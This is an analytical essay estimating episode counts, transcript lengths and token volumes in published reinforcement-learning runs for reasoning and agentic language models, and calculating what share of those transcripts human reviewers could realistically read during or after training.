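Responses lengthen more slowly during reinforcement learning when a model already writes at length beforehand. The Olmo 3 Think models had learned from worked examples of up to 32,000 tokens, and in the 7B run the average response got slightly shorter at first and then slowly longer. The 32B run may have followed the same pattern. Its first 750 steps took at most 576 seconds each, while the 1,550 steps of the extension averaged about 1,170 seconds. Longer responses would explain the increase, but so would more frequent stoppages.

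Some models' responses get shorter during training. In a preliminary run of about 55 steps, apparently with no reward for brevity, Bian and colleagues saw the average response drop from about 8,000 tokens to 6,300. The average length of the shortest correct answer found so far for each problem fell much faster, from about 5,500 tokens to about 1,000. The model could already solve many of the problems with much shorter responses than it usually gave.

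Response length also depends on how a recipe treats responses that hit the length cap. A response that is cut off usually has no final answer and counts as a failure, which teaches the model to finish sooner. Some recipes, including DAPO, leave these responses out of the update. The *Olmo 3* team did this in the first version of RL-Zero to save time in the trainer. They stopped in version 3.1 because the average response was longer when the model didn't learn from cut-off failures, and generating the longer responses took more time than the trainer saved.

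Many developers also control length deliberately. Lambert mentions a small length penalty in INTELLECT-2 and a cap that rose in stages during the training of Kimi 1.5. One penalty that Nohara and colleagues tested, called ALP, sets the reward at

r = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − β × length × max(accuracy, 1/G),

where β sets the strength of the penalty, accuracy is the share of attempts at that prompt that were right, and G is the number of attempts. Take β = 0.00002 (an invented value), 8 attempts and a correct response of 10,000 tokens. If 6 of the 8 attempts were right, the response loses 0.15 of its reward. If it was the only right one, it loses 0.025. The model learns to be brief on easy problems and can still write at length on hard ones.

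Bian and colleagues' method gives a correct response full reward if it is at most 10 per cent longer than the shortest correct answer so far to the same problem, and half the reward if it is longer than that. Over 300 steps, the average length fell by 69.4 per cent and accuracy on the training problems rose from 68.0 to 76.5 per cent. When the researchers gave long correct answers no reward, responses to MATH-500 shrank to 314 tokens and accuracy fell from 81.0 per cent before training to 43.6 per cent.

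Developers may want to limit length to improve accuracy as well as to reduce cost. In Nohara and colleagues' runs, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base with the ALP penalty scored 24.7 per cent on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per answer. The version without a penalty scored 19.5 per cent and used nearly twice as many tokens. All the models in these experiments had 8 billion weights or fewer, so the best length for a large model could be quite different.

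### Text outside the final run

Each total in the first table covers one run of a recipe the developers had already settled on. Finding the recipe took much more computing. Morrison and colleagues calculate that development used 6.85 million of Olmo 3's 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 82.2 per cent. For reinforcement learning, the share was 91 to 93 per cent.

Development therefore used 10 to 13 GPU-hours for every GPU-hour in a final reinforcement-learning run. If those hours produced episodes at the same rate, development would have added another 30 to 40 million episodes to the 3.07 million in the two Think runs. This estimate is very rough. The true number could be higher because the developers worked out the recipe on models with 7 billion weights or fewer, which produce more text per GPU-hour than the 32B model. It could also be lower, because some of the early runs used slower software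 and part of the computing probably went to testing saved versions of the model.

Individual trials were large enough to make a total of tens of millions of episodes plausible. The *Olmo 3* team compared two starting points for the 7B Think model by running 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from each. If the batches were the same size as in the final run, each of these trials produced 512,000 episodes, compared with 716,800 in the final run. The trials on single datasets, at 500 to 1,000 steps, would have added 256,000 to 512,000 episodes each.

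The developers also generated transcripts when they screened prompts before the 7B run, with eight attempts at each candidate. The 104,869 prompts they kept account for 838,952 attempts, and the rejected prompts would add more, so the screening alone produced more transcripts than the final run. Lambert lists six other models whose developers screened prompts this way, including INTELLECT-2, MiMo and Phi-4 Reasoning. Like the responses that DeepSeek generated for fine-tuning R1, these attempts are not episodes in the strict sense.

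A release can also include several final runs. The Olmo 3 release lists seven RL-Zero models, trained for maths, code and other purposes, but the table of settings has only one column for RL-Zero.

These omissions affect any claim about what share of the transcripts people read. If development runs produced transcripts at the same rate per GPU-hour as the final runs, a team that read 1 per cent of the final transcripts would have read less than 0.1 per cent of all the transcripts that the model and its predecessors produced during reinforcement learning. Transcripts from development may also be more useful to read, because developers can still fix a faulty verifier before the final run.

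### What computing power can reveal about closed laboratories

OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that keep their weights private generally do not publish the step counts, batch sizes or response lengths of their reinforcement-learning runs, and neither counting formula works without these figures. Lambert notes that Kimi 1.5 did come with a detailed technical report, although its developer did not release the model. Most companies disclose much less, even about their total computing. Morrison and colleagues describe the environmental costs of development and post-training as almost entirely unreported.

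Outsiders can try to estimate a company's computing power and convert it into episodes, but the published runs show how unreliable the conversion is.

| Run | GPU-hours | Episodes | Episodes per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 520 | 100,000 | 192 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 2,880 | 400,000 | 139 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,376 | 5,324,800 | 53 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 25,920 | 716,800 | 28 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 139,776 | 2,355,200 | 17 |
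| Tülu 3 405B | 11,776 | 139,200 | 12 |

(The last column is arithmetic, as are the Olmo 3 GPU-hours, which assume that every GPU was in use for the whole run.)

The highest rate is 16 times the lowest. At these rates, a reinforcement-learning run of exactly a million GPU-hours could have anywhere from 12 million to 192 million episodes. A closed company's rate could also be outside that range, because its model, chips and transcript lengths may be unlike those in any of these runs.

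Software alone can change the speed of a run severalfold. The *Olmo 3* team later repeated its 15-day 7B Think run with newer software and got similar results in six days. In a two-hour test on identical hardware, the old software generated 881 tokens per second and the new software generated 2,949.

The size of the run is usually unknown too. Denain and Wu (2026), cited by Morrison and colleagues, estimated from financial disclosures that final training runs account for 10 to 23 per cent of research and development computing at three major AI companies. That figure covers every kind of final training, including the initial training on ordinary text, so it sets an upper limit of 23 per cent for final reinforcement-learning runs but no lower limit.

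Computing power is more useful for setting an upper limit on total tokens than for estimating the number of episodes. An outsider can multiply a company's GPU-hours by the fastest plausible generation speed and be fairly confident that its models wrote no more tokens than that. Estimating episodes also requires their average length, which ranges from under 1,024 tokens in the largest Tülu run to over 10,000 in Olmo 3 Think. The token limit still helps in estimating what share of the transcripts a team could read, because reading capacity can also be measured in tokens.

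## Episode counts and lengths when the model acts as an agent

In the runs described so far, the model received a prompt and wrote one response. An agent works in a loop in which the model writes some reasoning and a command, a program runs the command, and the result goes back to the model. The transcript records this long exchange, and its length depends on which parts one counts.

NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Super model as an agent on software engineering tasks. In each episode, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), software starts an isolated environment with a copy of a code repository and gives the model a description of a problem. The model runs commands and edits files until it finishes or reaches a limit on the number of turns. The software then collects the changes and runs the repository's tests, and the model is rewarded only if they pass.

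In an invented example, a transcript from such an episode might begin with several pages of instructions and tool descriptions, followed by a bug report about wrong dates. The model reasons that the fault is probably in the date parser and searches for the parser's name. The search returns 30 lines from a dozen files. The model opens one file, which adds 400 lines of existing code to the transcript. Edits, error messages and test logs follow, and the transcript ends with a short message saying that the bug is gone. A reader has to follow the model's reasoning through a large amount of text that the model did not write.

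### Turns, written tokens and all tokens

Developers state the length of an agentic episode in turns, in tokens the model wrote, or in all tokens, including tool output.

Papers define "turn" differently. In *SPROUT* (2026), which presents a training method for software agents, a turn is one message from the model together with the results of its tool calls. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a turn is one round between a user and the agent, which may include several messages from the agent. If an agent sends 40 messages while handling one user request, it has taken 40 turns under SPROUT's definition and one under LOGIGEN's. Below, a turn is one message from the model plus any tool results.

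Training acts only on the tokens the model wrote. *K2-Horizon* (2026), for example, describes masking the text that comes from the environment. A figure for "tokens trained on" may therefore leave out all the tool output.

The total token count is closest to what a person would see on the screen. The context limit, which is the most text a model can take into account at one time, also applies to this count.

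Yao and He (2026), in *FlashNext-RL*, give enough detail to compare these measures for one run. At the software company Snowflake, they trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 125 billion weights, to fix problems in code repositories. They report averages for steps 5 to 15. A step took 1,344 seconds, during which the model wrote about 17,100 tokens per second and finished 1,393 episodes. That makes

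17,100 × 1,344 ÷ 1,393 ≈ 16,500 tokens written per episode.

In an average step, the trainer processed about 36.5 million tokens from 1,026 episodes. Yao and He give about 39 million for a full batch of 1,024. Episodes therefore averaged 36,000 to 38,000 tokens in total, and 37,000 is a reasonable middle figure.

The number of turns has to be assumed. The table uses 40 because most of the solved tasks took 20 to 60 turns in a study in *SWE-Master* (2026) of two other models' attempts at similar tasks.

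| Measure | Average episode |
|---|---|
| Turns | 40 (assumed) |
| Tokens the model wrote | 16,500 |
| All tokens, counting each once | 37,000 |
| All tokens, counting earlier text again at every turn | 738,000 |

The last row shows what *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) calls trajectory cost. The model processes the whole conversation again before each new message, so a file it opened in turn 5 counts again in turns 6, 7 and so on. If each of the 40 turns adds 925 tokens, the repeated input comes to 925 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 721,500 tokens, and the 16,500 tokens the model writes bring the total to 738,000. This total is useful for estimating a bill, because companies usually charge by the tokens a model processes, but it would overstate the amount of text to read by a factor of about 20.

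The written figure covers all 1,393 episodes, while the total covers only the slightly smaller set that the trainer used. Two other published numbers support the total. Episodes longer than 64,000 tokens made up 7.7 per cent of all episodes and held 19 per cent of the tokens, so they were about 2.5 times as long as the average. Since each had between 64,000 and 131,072 tokens, the average must be between about 26,000 and 53,000. The median episode had 29,000 tokens, and one in a hundred had more than 108,000.

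### Limits on turns and tokens

Developers publish limits on episode length more often than averages. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes five training runs at the data company Surge AI, four of them with tools. The limits were 250 turns for software tasks, 200 for office tasks in a simulated company, 50 for questions about charts and 20 for questions about documents. Each turn could have up to 32,768 tokens.

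Multiplying those limits for the software run gives 250 × 32,768 ≈ 8.2 million tokens per episode, but the context limit was 258,048 tokens, so an episode that kept its whole history could reach only about a thirtieth of that. The software also stopped any episode that lasted five hours.

Most episodes probably end well before the turn limit. The limits in these sources are mostly between 40 and 250 turns, while most solved tasks in *SWE-Master* took 20 to 60. The success rate in that study fell as the number of turns rose, so a person who read only short transcripts to save time would see a higher success rate than the full set has.

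Reinforcement learning can lengthen agentic transcripts, as it did in some of the pure reasoning runs. Mehta and Chen found that, after training, their models wrote 23 per cent more tokens per attempt on a chart benchmark and 107 per cent more on a software benchmark. These counts exclude tool output.

### What counts as one transcript

An agent that works long enough fills its context. Yao and He end the episode when that happens, so each transcript is one continuous text. Mehta and Chen had the software tell the model to wrap up, and in the office run they penalised turns that ignored the notice. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a web-browsing test in which the software deletes all earlier turns once the conversation passes a threshold, and the model continues from notes it saved with a memory tool. Other systems replace earlier turns with a summary. *Agent-R1* (2025),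 which describes a framework for training agents, lists selecting, reconstructing and compressing earlier text as options for different tasks.

Once text has been deleted from the context or replaced with a summary, the final context no longer holds the whole episode. Someone who reads only that context may see a confident summary of work without the work itself, while reading the complete input at every turn means seeing most of the text many times. A log that includes everything the model wrote and received exactly once avoids both problems, but the developer has to save it separately.

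The model may eventually decide for itself what to remove from its context. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports that Prime Intellect, the company behind the open model of that name, has been exploring tools that let a model cut its own context, prompt itself in separate branches and keep notes outside the conversation.

Episodes are even harder to count when several agents run at once. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests models as a main agent that divides a task among subagents, which work at the same time. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 was among the models that kept the most subagents running at once. The benchmark tested finished models, but a developer could train a model with the same setup.

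Suppose a main agent sends work to eight subagents. Each subagent has a transcript of 30,000 tokens and returns a report of 500. The main agent's own transcript, including the reports, has 14,000 tokens. The group makes one attempt and earns one reward, so this is one episode, but it produces nine transcripts with a total of 254,000 tokens. Someone who reads only the main agent's transcript reads about 5.5 per cent of the text and learns what the subagents did only from their own reports.

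Episodes can also overlap. The software in *SPROUT* can return to any saved point in an earlier attempt and let the model try a different continuation. If it starts four new 20-turn continuations after turn 30 of a 50-turn attempt, there are then five attempts of 50 turns each. They total 250 turns, but someone reading all five would need to read only 50 + (4 × 20) = 130, because the attempts share their first 30 turns.

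NVIDIA used another shortcut, PivotRL, to train Nemotron 3 Super because of the cost of full interactive episodes. PivotRL takes a recorded attempt by an expert model, stops at a turn where the model in training is unsure what to do, and has that model write the next action. The reward depends on how closely this action matches the expert's. Each episode contains only one new turn, though the history the model reads first may be long. NVIDIA applied PivotRL to programming, search, terminal use and conversation, and also ran complete software episodes in a separate stage.

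A single transcript may come from slightly different versions of the model. During the training of Nemotron 3 Super, the machines running the episodes received new weights while episodes were still under way. The trainer in INTELLECT-3 also updated weights during episodes, because waiting for every episode to finish would have more than doubled the time per step.

A transcript is the text of one episode, so it includes everything any agent wrote or received during one scored attempt, even text the software later removed from the context.

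### Published counts

The table lists agentic runs that have enough published detail to work out at least the number of episodes per step. Figures in italics are calculated, and a dash marks a missing figure. INTELLECT-3 and the main stage of Nemotron 3 Super mixed agentic tasks with maths, code and other tasks that need no tools.

| Run | Episodes per step | Steps | Episodes | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
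| Robot planner calling ready-made skills | 384 | 6 | 2,304 | 100 turns |
| Robot planner writing control code | 384 | 15 | *5,760* | 32,768 tokens per response |
| FlashNext-RL, software, steps 5–15 only | 1,393 on average | 11 | 15,323 | 131,072 tokens in all |
| Web-shopping agent | *128* | 200 | *25,600* | – |
| Search agent | 512 | 122 | *62,464* | – |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, tool use | 512 | – | – | – |
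| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, software | 1,024 | – | – | 196,608 tokens in all |
| INTELLECT-3, mixed tasks | *4,096* | – | – | 65,536 tokens in all |
| Nemotron 3 Super, main stage, mixed tasks | 4,096 | *about 293* | about 1.2 million | 49,000, later 64,000 written tokens |

The INTELLECT-3 team trained the search agent, a model with 4 billion weights, to check that their web-search tasks worked. The model made 16 attempts at a question each time that question came up in training. The 62,464 episodes drew on about 2,200 questions, so each question got about 28 attempts on average.

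Each training step for INTELLECT-3 used 256 prompts with 16 attempts per prompt, or 4,096 episodes, and took about 1,500 seconds. The whole project, including fine-tuning and trial runs, occupied a cluster of 512 GPUs for two months, which is enough time for about 3,500 such steps, or 14 million episodes. The final run had only part of the two months, so it must have used well under 14 million episodes.

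*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, gives a total of 1.2 million episodes over 21 kinds of task for Nemotron 3 Super. NVIDIA's own report gives 4,096 episodes per step, so the main stage took about 293 steps if the 1.2 million covers that stage alone.

The web-shopping run is one of several small experiments in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025). One method it compares used 128 copies of a simulated shop, or 256 copies of a box-pushing puzzle, for 200 steps. At one episode per copy per step, that is 25,600 or 51,200 episodes. The step sizes for Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a model meant to run on local machines, are from *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026).

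The reinforcement learning on software engineering in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) probably wasn't agentic, although its description can sound that way. Each step used 128 prompts with 16 attempts at each. The 8-billion-weight model trained for 60 steps, or 122,880 episodes, and the 14-billion-weight model for 120 steps, or 245,760 episodes. The settings allow up to 32,000 tokens of input and a single response of at most 16,000, which suggests that the model received the relevant code in its prompt and wrote one answer without running commands.

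As with the reasoning runs, the number of tasks is a poor guide to the number of episodes. *GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, mentions more than 10,000 software-engineering environments for agentic training. Assuming 16 attempts at each, one pass would produce more than 160,000 episodes, but the total depends on how many passes the developers made and how they mixed these tasks with terminal and search tasks.

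Like the Olmo 3 software, FlashNext-RL discarded groups with identical rewards, which removed 26 per cent of its finished episodes. Agentic runs can also lose episodes when a sandbox, the isolated environment in which commands run, crashes mid-episode. The INTELLECT-3 software then cancels the episode and leaves it out of the update. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a similar rule that excludes episodes with errors from its software-engineering experiments. The abandoned transcripts may be worth reading to check whether the model caused the crash.

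### A run small enough to read in full

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRoboRL*, trained a language model with 9 billion weights to plan for a simulated robot. The model calls skills that a separate, frozen model carries out, then chooses its next step based on the result. An episode ends after at most 100 turns or two hours, and the reward is 1 if the simulator confirms that the robot completed the task.

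Training went in rounds. In each round the model made six attempts at each of 64 starting situations, and the researchers then updated the weights several times before collecting new episodes. The version they report came after six rounds:

6 rounds × 64 situations × 6 attempts = 2,304 episodes.

FlashNext-RL produced more than that in two steps. A small team could read all 2,304 transcripts from the six rounds up to the version Liu and colleagues chose, although some of the content is images. Liu and colleagues then ran three more rounds, so the full run had 9 × 384 = 3,456 episodes, and the share that people could read should be calculated from that total.

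From the 2,304 episodes, the researchers selected 26,052 responses for training, at most 16 per episode. That is an average of 11.3 per episode, but the episodes were longer than that on average, because some had more than 16 turns and any group whose six attempts all succeeded or all failed contributed no responses. The whole run had between 26,052 turns and 230,400, the most possible with a limit of 100 turns per episode.

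In this run, multiplying the 206 updates by the 128 items in each batch gives 26,368, which is more than 11 times the number of episodes. Each item was a single response, so the product is close to the number of responses instead. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates apps through their graphical interface, and its training batches were also built from turns because whole episodes were too long to train on as single sequences. For runs like these, the counting formula should use the number of rounds of collection instead of the number of updates.

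Liu and colleagues saved the exact input and output of every call to the model and trained on those records rather than on a complete transcript. The software around the model may drop images or earlier reasoning between calls, so a transcript assembled at the end may not match what the model received at each turn. A reviewer trying to understand a strange decision by the model would need the same records.

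A second version of the planner wrote control code instead of calling skills. It trained for 15 rounds, or 5,760 episodes, two and a half times as many as the other version. To prepare it, the researchers had collected 979 successful episodes from a larger model, with 2,370 usable turns, or about 2.4 per episode. If the planner's own episodes were about as short, its training run had only about 14,000 turns, though the total could be higher because failed attempts may have taken longer.

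### Whether agentic runs use fewer episodes than reasoning runs

These figures are too few to show whether agentic training generally uses fewer episodes than reasoning training. Every purely agentic run in the table with a known total has fewer episodes than the smallest reasoning run counted earlier, Tülu 3 8B with 100,000. But the reasoning runs produced models for release, while the agentic ones were mostly research experiments. The FlashNext-RL figures cover 11 steps of a test of training software, and Yao and He don't claim that the model improved at its tasks. Comparing their 15,323 episodes with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million therefore gives little indication of how long a company would train an agent it meant to sell.

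The purely agentic runs in the table collected between 128 and about 1,400 episodes per step, which overlaps with the range of 224 to 1,856 for the reasoning runs. Any difference in total episodes would have to come from the number of steps, which is the figure most often missing. The one large total that includes agentic episodes, 1.2 million for Nemotron 3 Super, is between the totals for Olmo 3 7B Think and Olmo 3.1 32B Think, but an unknown part of it came from tasks without tools.

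Cost alone would not keep a large company from running millions of agentic episodes, though it is the best reason to expect fewer of them. A model waiting for tests to finish takes up a place on the machines without writing anything, and in FlashNext-RL about a third of the places were waiting at any time. Even so, that run used 32 GPUs for 22.4 minutes per step, or about 12 GPU-hours, and finished about 117 episodes per GPU-hour, compared with 53 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and 17 for Olmo 3.1 32B Think. Faster chips and a model that uses only 6 billion of its weights for each token probably explain most of the difference. At this speed, matching the 2,355,200 episodes of Olmo 3.1 would take about 26 days on the same 32 GPUs.

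The FlashNext-RL model wrote about 16,500 tokens per episode, more than the average for any reasoning run with a published or estimated figure. Tool output and instructions more than doubled the length of the transcripts. Those 11 steps produced some 570 million tokens in about four hours, over two thirds of the maximum the entire Tülu 3 70B run could have written. An agentic run with as many episodes as Olmo 3.1 and transcripts as long as FlashNext-RL's would produce about 87 billion tokens, more than three times the estimate for Olmo 3.1.

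## How fast people read, and the share a team could cover

Ten people each reading four hours a day while the model trained could have read about 1 per cent of the transcripts from Tülu 3 8B. The same team could have read about one transcript in 1,300 for Olmo 3.1 32B Think, and about one in 4,100 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each estimate is the amount of text the team could read divided by the amount the run produced. Earlier sections estimated the amount produced, and the amount the team could read depends on reading speed.

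### Reading speed in tokens

In *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), Brysbaert combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most between 175 and 300. He concluded that the 300 words per minute many people assume when estimating reading times is too high. People read fiction a little faster, at about 260, probably because its words are shorter.

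The figure of 300 words per minute comes partly from tests with short, easy passages. In one, students read 30-word paragraphs and marked the word in each that didn't fit the meaning. They averaged about 309 words per minute, but the test lasted under two minutes. In a similar ten-minute test with harder paragraphs, first-year students read 212 words per minute.

Training can't raise reading speed much, because the eyes limit it. They stop about four times a second and see about seven letters clearly at each stop, which comes to 1,680 letters a minute. At six characters per word, including the space, that is 280 words per minute. Brysbaert also cites a review that found speeds above 1,000 words per minute impossible without a severe loss of understanding.

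Dividing by three quarters of a word per token gives

238 words per minute × 60 ÷ 0.75 = 19,040 tokens per hour.

At this speed, a 10,000-token transcript takes about 31 minutes to read. A Tülu 3 response that reached the 2,048-token cap takes six and a half minutes, and the average FlashNext-RL transcript, at 37,000 tokens, takes almost two hours.

The conversion from words to tokens is a rule of thumb for ordinary English prose, and it is least reliable for maths and code. Models split notation into many small tokens, so a page of algebra can have many tokens but few words. At half a word per token, the formula would give a reading speed of 28,560 tokens per hour, which is too high because people don't read equations faster than prose. The estimates below therefore use 19,040 tokens per hour for all transcripts, although this is probably too fast for most mathematical ones.

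The speed is probably also optimistic because people read difficult text more slowly. In one experiment that Brysbaert describes, people read easy text at 262 words per minute and difficult text at 182. The difficult text began with a remark about how history is sometimes made suddenly and sometimes almost unnoticed, which is much easier to read than several thousand tokens of algebra.

Attention also wanders. When researchers interrupted readers after random sentences of a difficult text, the readers had been thinking about something else 42 per cent of the time. In another study, students took 34 minutes to read a textbook chapter in a laboratory and 69 minutes at home, with no difference in how well they understood it. A reviewer reading at the home pace would get through about half as many transcripts as one reading at the laboratory pace.

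People also read more slowly in a second language. Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one response, so a reviewer would need to know both languages.

Skimming is faster, but the figures for it are less well supported. Carver, an earlier reading researcher, proposed that readers have five "gears": 138 words per minute for memorizing a text, 200 for learning it, 300 for ordinary reading, 450 for skimming and 650 for scanning for particular words. Brysbaert found no evidence for separate gears, apart from the difference between reading a text and scanning it. Carver's skimming speed is still useful for a rough upper estimate.

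### How much longer checking takes

Reading a transcript through is only the first part of checking it. Several research teams have reported how long people took to review records of agents' work, with figures ranging from about ten minutes to about two hours per transcript.

The shortest review time is from *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which covers industrial workflows run by several agents. Reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes checking each transcript for fabricated information. An average reader covers 2,500 to 3,800 tokens in that time, so either the transcripts were short or the reviewers skipped parts of them.

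Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, reduced the work by asking people to judge only the errors that a language model had flagged. Their three annotators, each with more than ten years of experience in data science and language processing, took about 20 minutes for a customer-service transcript and 30 minutes for one in which an agent wrote code to analyse data. They didn't review transcripts with no flagged errors, so this method can't find errors in those.

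People who had to find the errors themselves took longer. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging marked the errors in 148 transcripts of agents searching the web or fixing bugs. The first pass took 30 to 40 minutes per transcript, and rounds of verification raised the total to 110 to 120 minutes. The annotators found 841 errors, or five to six per transcript.

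The slowest reviews are in *AgentHorizon* (2026), where reviewers checked recordings of people instead of models. Annotators recorded themselves carrying out 850 long computer tasks, for a total of 166 hours, or an average of about 12 minutes each. According to the company that supplied the annotators, the first review of each session took 1.7 hours, nearly nine times as long as watching the recording. Two later reviews brought the total to 3.15 hours per session. The whole project took 6,077.5 hours instead of the estimated 1,960 because the reviewers needed extra passes to agree on their standards.

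The failed search-agent transcripts in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 65,100 tokens over 73 messages, and one of that length would take 3.4 hours to read at normal speed. The researchers judged that reading them all in full would be too slow, so they had a model suggest where to look first.

A reviewer can therefore finish a long transcript faster by skipping most of it, but a transcript reviewed this way does not count towards the reading share.

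The estimates below assume that checking one transcript takes two hours, based on the time Deshpande and colleagues' annotators took. That is about four times as long as it takes to read 10,000 tokens. An average FlashNext-RL transcript takes almost exactly two hours just to read, so the assumption is probably too low for those. None of these teams timed people checking mathematics. Checking routine working might take much less than two hours, but a hard problem that the reviewer has to solve first, like the equation in the R1-Zero extract, could take longer.

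### The formula and three cases

The share of a run that a team could read is

reading share = (people × hours × tokens per hour) ÷ (episodes × mean length),

where "hours" means the number of hours each person spends reading during the whole run, and the mean length is in tokens.

This gives the share of tokens, which equals the share of transcripts only if the transcripts the team reads are of average length. A team that chose the shortest ones could report a higher share of transcripts for the same work, but would see fewer episodes in which the model struggled.

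No developer in the earlier sections publishes how many people read transcripts during training or how long they spent reading them, so the three cases are assumptions.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 10 | 50 |
| Hours of reading per person per day | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Words per minute | 175 | 238 | 300 |
| Tokens per person per hour | 14,000 | 19,040 | 24,000 |
| Tokens per day for the team | 84,000 | 761,600 | 7.2 million |

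The reading speeds are Brysbaert's average and the two ends of the range for most adults. The high case would require 50 people to do little except read transcripts. The central case takes into account that few people can concentrate on difficult text for a full working day. All three cases assume that the team reads every day of the run, including weekends, and count part of a day in proportion.

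For R1-Zero, the central case works out as follows. Training took 198 hours, or 8.25 days, so ten people would read for 10 × 4 × 8.25 = 330 hours. At 19,040 tokens per hour they would cover about 6.3 million tokens. The run produced an estimated 25.8 billion, so the share is

6.3 million ÷ 25.8 billion = 0.024 per cent,

or about 1,300 of the 5.3 million transcripts.

### Results for five runs

The developers published the lengths of the three reasoning runs and the step times of FlashNext-RL. The token totals are estimates from the earlier sections, except for the robot planner's.

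| Run | Length of run | Tokens in all transcripts | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 2.7 days | at most 205 million | 0.11% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 8.25 days | 25.8 billion | 0.003% | 0.024% | 0.23% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think, all 2,300 steps | 26 days | at least 26.4 billion | 0.008% | 0.075% | 0.71% |
| FlashNext-RL, 11 steps | 4.1 hours | 567 million | 0.003% | 0.023% | 0.22% |
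| Robot planner, all nine rounds | 7 days (assumed) | 35 million (assumed) | 1.7% | 15% | 100% |

The shares for Tülu 3 8B are minimums, because its token total is based on every response reaching the cap. If responses averaged a quarter of the cap, the central team could have read 4 per cent. The shares for Olmo 3.1 are maximums, because its episodes averaged more than the 10,000 tokens assumed for the first 750 steps.

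The row for the robot planner is only a rough illustration. Liu and colleagues report 3,456 episodes but not the average transcript length or the duration of the run, so the table assumes 10,000 tokens per episode (20 turns of 500 tokens) and a run of one week. On those assumptions, the central team would need about 45 days to read everything, and the high team would need five. If the transcripts were twice as long, the first two percentages would halve, but the high team would still read about 73 per cent. The transcripts also include images, which the reading speed does not cover.

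The result for FlashNext-RL includes tool output. If the team read only the 16,500 tokens per episode that the model wrote, it would cover about 0.05 per cent of the model's text but would often have to guess what the model was responding to.

A team could read almost the same share of the transcripts from R1-Zero and FlashNext-RL, although one run lasted over eight days and the other about four hours. If the team reads only while the model trains, doubling the length of a run doubles both the text it produces and the time the team has to read it. The share therefore depends on how fast the run produces text compared with how fast the team reads it.

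R1-Zero produced about 36,000 tokens per second on 512 GPUs. On only 32 GPUs, FlashNext-RL added about 38,000 tokens per second to its transcripts, more than half of them from tools and instructions. A person reads about five tokens per second, so keeping up with R1-Zero would take nearly 7,000 people reading without sleep.

The gap is just as wide for a single training step. Each R1-Zero step used 512 transcripts, which would take one person about 130 hours to read, and a new step started about every 69 seconds on average. A FlashNext-RL step took 22 minutes and produced transcripts that would take about 2,700 hours to read.

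### Staff needed to read 1 per cent and 100 per cent

The formula can also be turned round to give the number of people needed for a chosen share:

people = share × total tokens ÷ (days × hours per day × tokens per hour).

The table uses the central reading speed of 19,040 tokens per hour. The middle columns assume that everyone reads four hours a day and finishes by the end of the run. The last column gives the total reading time in person-years of 2,000 hours.

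| Run | People to read 1% | People to read 100% | Person-years to read 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | at most 10 | at most 990 | at most 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 410 | 41,100 | 680 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | at least 130 | at least 13,300 | at least 690 |
| FlashNext-RL, 11 steps | 435 | 43,500 | 15 |
| Robot planner (assumed length and duration) | 1 | 65 | 0.9 |

A person-year of 2,000 hours assumes eight hours of uninterrupted reading on each of 250 days. At four hours a day, the same reading would take two years, so reading everything R1-Zero generated would take about 1,360 people one year.

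Morrison and colleagues report 18.7 billion tokens for Olmo 3 32B Think, which would take about 490 person-years to read. The table gives 690 because it also includes the first 750 steps of the run, which the 18.7 billion figure probably leaves out.

For Tülu 3 8B, a company could realistically hire enough people to read everything. The other two reasoning runs would need a workforce the size of a large company's. Reading the FlashNext-RL transcripts would take only 15 person-years, but the run produced them in four hours. The table lists so many readers for that run because they would have to finish in the same four hours, and a team that could take longer would need far fewer.

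Developers can keep reading after training ends. Ten people reading four hours a day, 250 days a year, would cover about 190 million tokens a year. At that rate, they could read all the text from Tülu 3 8B in about 13 months, even if every response reached the cap. The text from R1-Zero would take them about 136 years.

Reading after the run also has a drawback. Someone who finds a flaw in the verifier a year later can explain what went wrong, but it is too late to stop the run and fix the flaw, as they could have done during the first day of training.

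### Which assumption matters most

Each row of the table below changes one assumption about R1-Zero and keeps the rest of the central case. In the central case, a team could cover 0.024 per cent of the transcripts.

| Assumption | Range | Share | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 to 50 | 0.007% to 0.12% | 17 |
| Hours of reading per day | 2 to 6 | 0.012% to 0.037% | 3 |
| Number of episodes | 5.3 million to 2.25 million | 0.024% to 0.058% | 2.4 |
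| Words per minute | 175 to 300 | 0.018% to 0.031% | 1.7 |
| Mean length in the last 2,200 steps | 16,000 to 8,000 tokens | 0.018% to 0.024% | 1.4 |

The number of readers has by far the largest effect on the share, and it is the only one of the five inputs that a developer can change by a large factor, by hiring more people. Reading speed has little effect within the human range. Even if the whole team read 1,000 words per minute, the share would be only 0.10 per cent.

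The share of transcripts a team could read depends more on the size of the team than on the two uncertain figures for the run, the number of episodes and their length. Even the low estimate of 2.25 million episodes, which comes from the epoch count, raises the share only to 0.058 per cent. Ten people could therefore have read well under 1 per cent of R1-Zero's transcripts, whether it trained on 88,000 or 208,000 questions.

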